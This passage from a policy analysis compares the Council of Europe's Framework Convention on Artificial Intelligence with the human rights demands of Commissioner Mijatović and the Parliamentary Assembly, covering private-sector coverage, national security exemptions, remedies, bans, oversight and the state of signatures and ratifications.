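The Convention, which the Committee of Ministers adopted on 17 May 2024, comes close to what Mijatović had asked for on independent oversight and meets part of her demand on remedies. It leaves governments much of the discretion over companies and national security that she had wanted to limit, and it does not include a right to human review or common criteria for bans.

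Parliamentarians used her statement, although she had left office by then. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic member of the Parliamentary Assembly, reproduced four of Mijatović's five demands in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report written to prepare the Assembly's opinion on the draft. The Assembly adopted the opinion on 18 April 2024, by 66 votes to none according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*. The opinion, *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, 2024), lists eleven amendments, several of them close to what Mijatović wanted, but the final treaty contains none of the eleven.

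### Private companies

Under Article 3(1)(a) of the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), each party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. Under Article 3(1)(b), each party "shall address risks and impacts" from all other companies' use of AI, in a way that conforms with the treaty's purpose. When it signs or ratifies, it must declare how it will do this, either by applying Chapters II to VI, which contain most of the treaty's substantive rules, or by taking "other appropriate measures". It can amend its declaration at any time, and the clause does not prevent it from switching from the stricter option to the looser one. Whichever it chooses, it may not cut back its existing human rights obligations, and it must report on what it has done within two years of becoming a party.

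The term "opt-in", used for the American proposal of 2023, fits only the first option in the final clause, under which a government chooses to apply Chapters II to VI to companies. A government that does not choose this option must still deal with companies, and every party must declare its position. Under the 2023 proposal, a government could have made no declaration and had no obligations regarding companies.

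Under the second option, according to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe published with the treaty, addressing risks "is not merely acknowledging those risks". But a party need not pass new legislation and may rely on voluntary measures. The drafters expected these parties' approach "to develop over time" and set no deadline. A government could therefore argue that it had complied by encouraging the industry to write a code of conduct.

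That would not satisfy Mijatović, who wanted states to create a legal and regulatory framework that effectively protects people from violations by companies. The first option comes much closer, but most of the obligations in Chapters II to VI require parties to "adopt or maintain" measures, which need not be laws.

Suppose a supermarket chain uses AI to sort job applications, and the software rejects a disabled applicant. If her country applies Chapters II to VI to companies, the country must have measures to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination. If the system can significantly affect human rights, she should also be able to get enough information to contest the decision, and to complain to an authority.

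If her country has chosen other measures, it does not owe her any of these specific protections under the treaty. The government might publish guidance for recruiters and point to its existing discrimination law. She could sue under that law, but the court might be unable to examine the algorithm properly, as happened in Bologna in the food-delivery case. She could not sue the supermarket under the treaty itself in either country, because the treaty's obligations fall on states.

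Ævarsdóttir called the system "à la carte". She reports that the version circulated before the final plenary included opt-out clauses. She says she could have accepted one of them, which set strict conditions and still required a government to address the risks from companies. The Drafting Group, which excluded both her and the campaigners, produced the final wording at the very end, with no meaningful discussion in the plenary. She proposed no amendment on companies because she thought reopening the compromise was unrealistic.

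The Assembly agreed with her, calling the different treatment of companies "a significant loophole" and noting that it departed from the Commissioner's position. It asked all Council of Europe members to choose the first option. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) also criticises the clause as unclear and argues that this could jeopardise the treaty's overall aim, given how much AI the private sector develops and uses.

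### National security and defence

Under the national security clause, Article 3(2), a party does not have to apply the treaty to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", "with the understanding that" these activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the country's democratic institutions. The clause resembles option A in the December 2023 draft, except that the interests no longer have to be "essential".

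The wording of the clause does not meet Mijatović's test. She asked that exemptions be necessary, but an activity only has to be "related to" national security to be exempt. The clause also does not mention a legal basis or proportionality.

The test does appear in the explanatory report, which states that security activities that interfere with human rights must have a basis in law and, as far as a country's obligations require it, be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. But this passage describes what other human rights treaties already require and adds no test of the Convention's own. It is unclear whether a government that ignored the "understanding" would lose the exemption or only breach those other treaties.

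The explanatory report narrows the exemption. The treaty still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and it covers systems with both security and civilian uses when they are used for civilian purposes. This helps only if governments apply these limits honestly, and SecurityWeek pointed out that in times of high tension a country could define almost anything as national security.

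Ævarsdóttir was firmer on national security than on companies and could not accept a full exemption. She noted that the Council of Europe's modernised data protection convention covers national security but allows exceptions, so there was a precedent for including the security services in a treaty. She also noted that parties do not have to report on their use of the exemption. The Assembly proposed letting a party restrict the treaty only where an activity was "necessary" to protect national security or defence, which is close to what Mijatović wanted.

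Defence gets even less scrutiny. Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence" without conditions, using wording from the Council of Europe's Statute. According to the explanatory report, international law still covers military AI, but the exclusion does not meet her test. The research exemption is narrower. It applies only to systems not yet available for use, and not to testing that could interfere with human rights.

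If the police use face recognition at a railway station to find a robbery suspect, the treaty applies. The government must have measures to assess the risks, and anyone who suffers a rights violation because the system misidentifies them must have a way to complain. If the security service runs the same software on the same cameras to look for foreign agents, the government may leave this use outside the treaty. It then has no duty under the treaty to assess the risks, provide oversight or report on the use.

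Within Europe, defenders of the exemption can fairly reply that the European Convention on Human Rights still binds the security services of all 46 member states. A passer-by could take the service to the national courts and eventually to the European Court of Human Rights, which would examine whether the surveillance was lawful, necessary and proportionate. Europeans mainly lose the protection of duties to assess and document risks beforehand. The loss matters most for secret surveillance, since people who do not know that a camera has identified them are unlikely to sue.

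The reply fails outside Europe, as CINGO had warned in 2023. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel have all signed the AI treaty, but they cannot join the European Convention on Human Rights. They are parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty that also limits what governments may do in the name of security, but no international court enforces it. Mijatović's condition would therefore have added the most protection in countries like these, which were outside her office's mandate.

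### Remedies and human review

Article 14 requires "accessible and effective remedies" for human rights violations that result from AI. The explanatory report traces this language partly to Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which Mijatović had cited. However, parties must provide these remedies only to the extent that their international obligations already require them, and in a way consistent with their domestic legal systems. Europeans therefore already had the basic right, while elsewhere it depends on which obligations a country has already accepted.

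The detailed rules are more useful. A party must ensure that someone affected by an AI decision has enough information to contest it and can complain to a competent authority. This partly addresses Mijatović's 2023 complaint about secretive companies. But each party decides which systems significantly affect human rights and when a system has "substantially informed" a decision. A government might conclude that software that only ranks candidates for a human recruiter is not covered.

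The treaty meets her demands less well on human review. The December 2023 draft had recognised its importance, but Article 15 of the final text does not mention it. The article requires effective procedural safeguards for people where AI significantly affects human rights, but only those that domestic and international law already provide. Human review appears only in the explanatory report, as an example. Her demand was not unusual, since the preparatory committee, the CAHAI, had favoured a mandatory right to human review in the public sector, with limited exceptions. The Assembly asked unsuccessfully for the words "human review" to be restored.

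Mijatović called for unambiguous obligations, but Article 15 requires a party only to "seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The negotiators chose the weaker of the two wordings in the December draft. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law told SecurityWeek that the treaty's principles and obligations were "overbroad and fraught with caveats", and doubted that anyone could enforce them effectively.

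The treaty's caveats include repeated references to domestic law. According to the explanatory report, these should matter only where domestic law protects people better than international law does, so they should not excuse a country with poor laws.

### Bans and moratoria

Mijatović wanted clear criteria for identifying and banning unacceptable risks in all the countries that joined. Under Article 16(4), each party must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The explanatory report confirms that each party decides for itself what is incompatible, and whether to respond with a ban or a milder measure.

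A government could therefore conclude that emotion recognition in schools violates children's rights, consider a ban, and decide only to issue guidance to head teachers. Another government could find nothing wrong with the same system. Neither would clearly have broken Article 16(4). The December draft was stronger on this point because it would have required a mechanism for bans.

The rest of Article 16 requires all parties to consider the severity and probability of harm, monitor risks and, where appropriate, test systems before first use. These requirements do not define when a risk becomes unacceptable. Ævarsdóttir hoped that later instruments would fill this gap, or that the Conference of the Parties, the body of governments that will follow up on the treaty, would give examples of prohibited uses.

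### Independent oversight

In May 2023 Mijatović wrote that it was not yet clear whether the treaty would oblige its parties to set up supervisory authorities. As she wanted, Article 26 requires each party to have one or more mechanisms to oversee compliance, and to ensure that they work "independently and impartially" and have the necessary powers, expertise and resources. A party may use existing bodies, as she had accepted. If it creates a new one, it must promote co-operation with existing human rights structures "where practicable".

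Mijatović had described a supervisor that could investigate companies, handle complaints and suspend a system after a violation. Article 26 requires less, leaving each government to decide which powers are "necessary". The Assembly wanted to add powers to investigate and to act on complaints. ENNHRI thought the oversight provisions were not robust enough at either the national or the international level.

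Its criticism of the treaty's international oversight is well founded. The Conference of the Parties will consist of government representatives, and its recommendations on interpreting and applying the treaty will not be binding. No court or independent committee of experts will examine how countries carry out the treaty.

### The case for the compromise

When the treaty opened for signature in Vilnius, Secretary General Marija Pejčinović Burić called it "a strong and balanced text" with a potentially global reach, according to Irish Tech News. The best argument for it is that a stricter treaty would have had fewer members and that a flexible one can improve. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, also links how the treaty covers public authorities and private actors to the setting in which governments negotiated it.

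The concessions brought in the signatures of all five countries that had threatened to stay out, including the United States. But none of them had ratified the treaty by late October 2026, so the Europeans had not yet received any binding commitment in return.

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe expected regular reports to create peer pressure on governments, including those of non-member states, to cover companies fully. Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director who thought the draft fell short, pointed out that similar committees had helped turn the organisation's data protection and cybercrime conventions into global benchmarks. This is a reasonable precedent for companies, on which every party must report, but a poor one for national security, where the reporting duty does not apply.

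### Signatures, ratifications and declarations

None of these mechanisms is operating yet. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, the latest being Albania, which signed on 15 June. Only the European Union had ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

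The treaty needs five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe member states, and takes effect at least three months after that, so it cannot be in force in December 2026. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, and none of its 27 member states has signed in its own name. Unless that changes, the three will have to come from the Council's 19 non-EU members, 15 of which have signed.

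Only three signatories have made a declaration about companies. Norway declared that it "shall apply" Chapters II to VI to them. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" but did not specify any, so other governments have little information about what it intends to do. Its choice also went against the Assembly's appeal to Council of Europe members, including Ukraine, to choose full application.

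The EU formally chose to apply the treaty in full, but "through the implementation of" its AI Act, adding that other EU law may contribute. This suits the European Commission, which had wanted a treaty that matched the Act. It also ties the treaty's effect on companies in the EU to a law that the EU can amend without asking the other parties. If the EU postpones or relaxes a requirement of the Act, people also lose that protection under the treaty, unless other EU law provides it. The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for national security, according to an EU text reproduced by EU Monitor, so it does not close the treaty's gap on security.

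The United States signed the treaty on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, while Joe Biden was president. It has neither ratified the treaty nor made a declaration. If it ratifies, it will have to choose between the two options for companies, and its position in the negotiation suggests that it would choose other measures. As a federal country, it could also use Article 33 to limit its obligations in line with the division of powers between its central government and its states, as long as the treaty applies to the central government.
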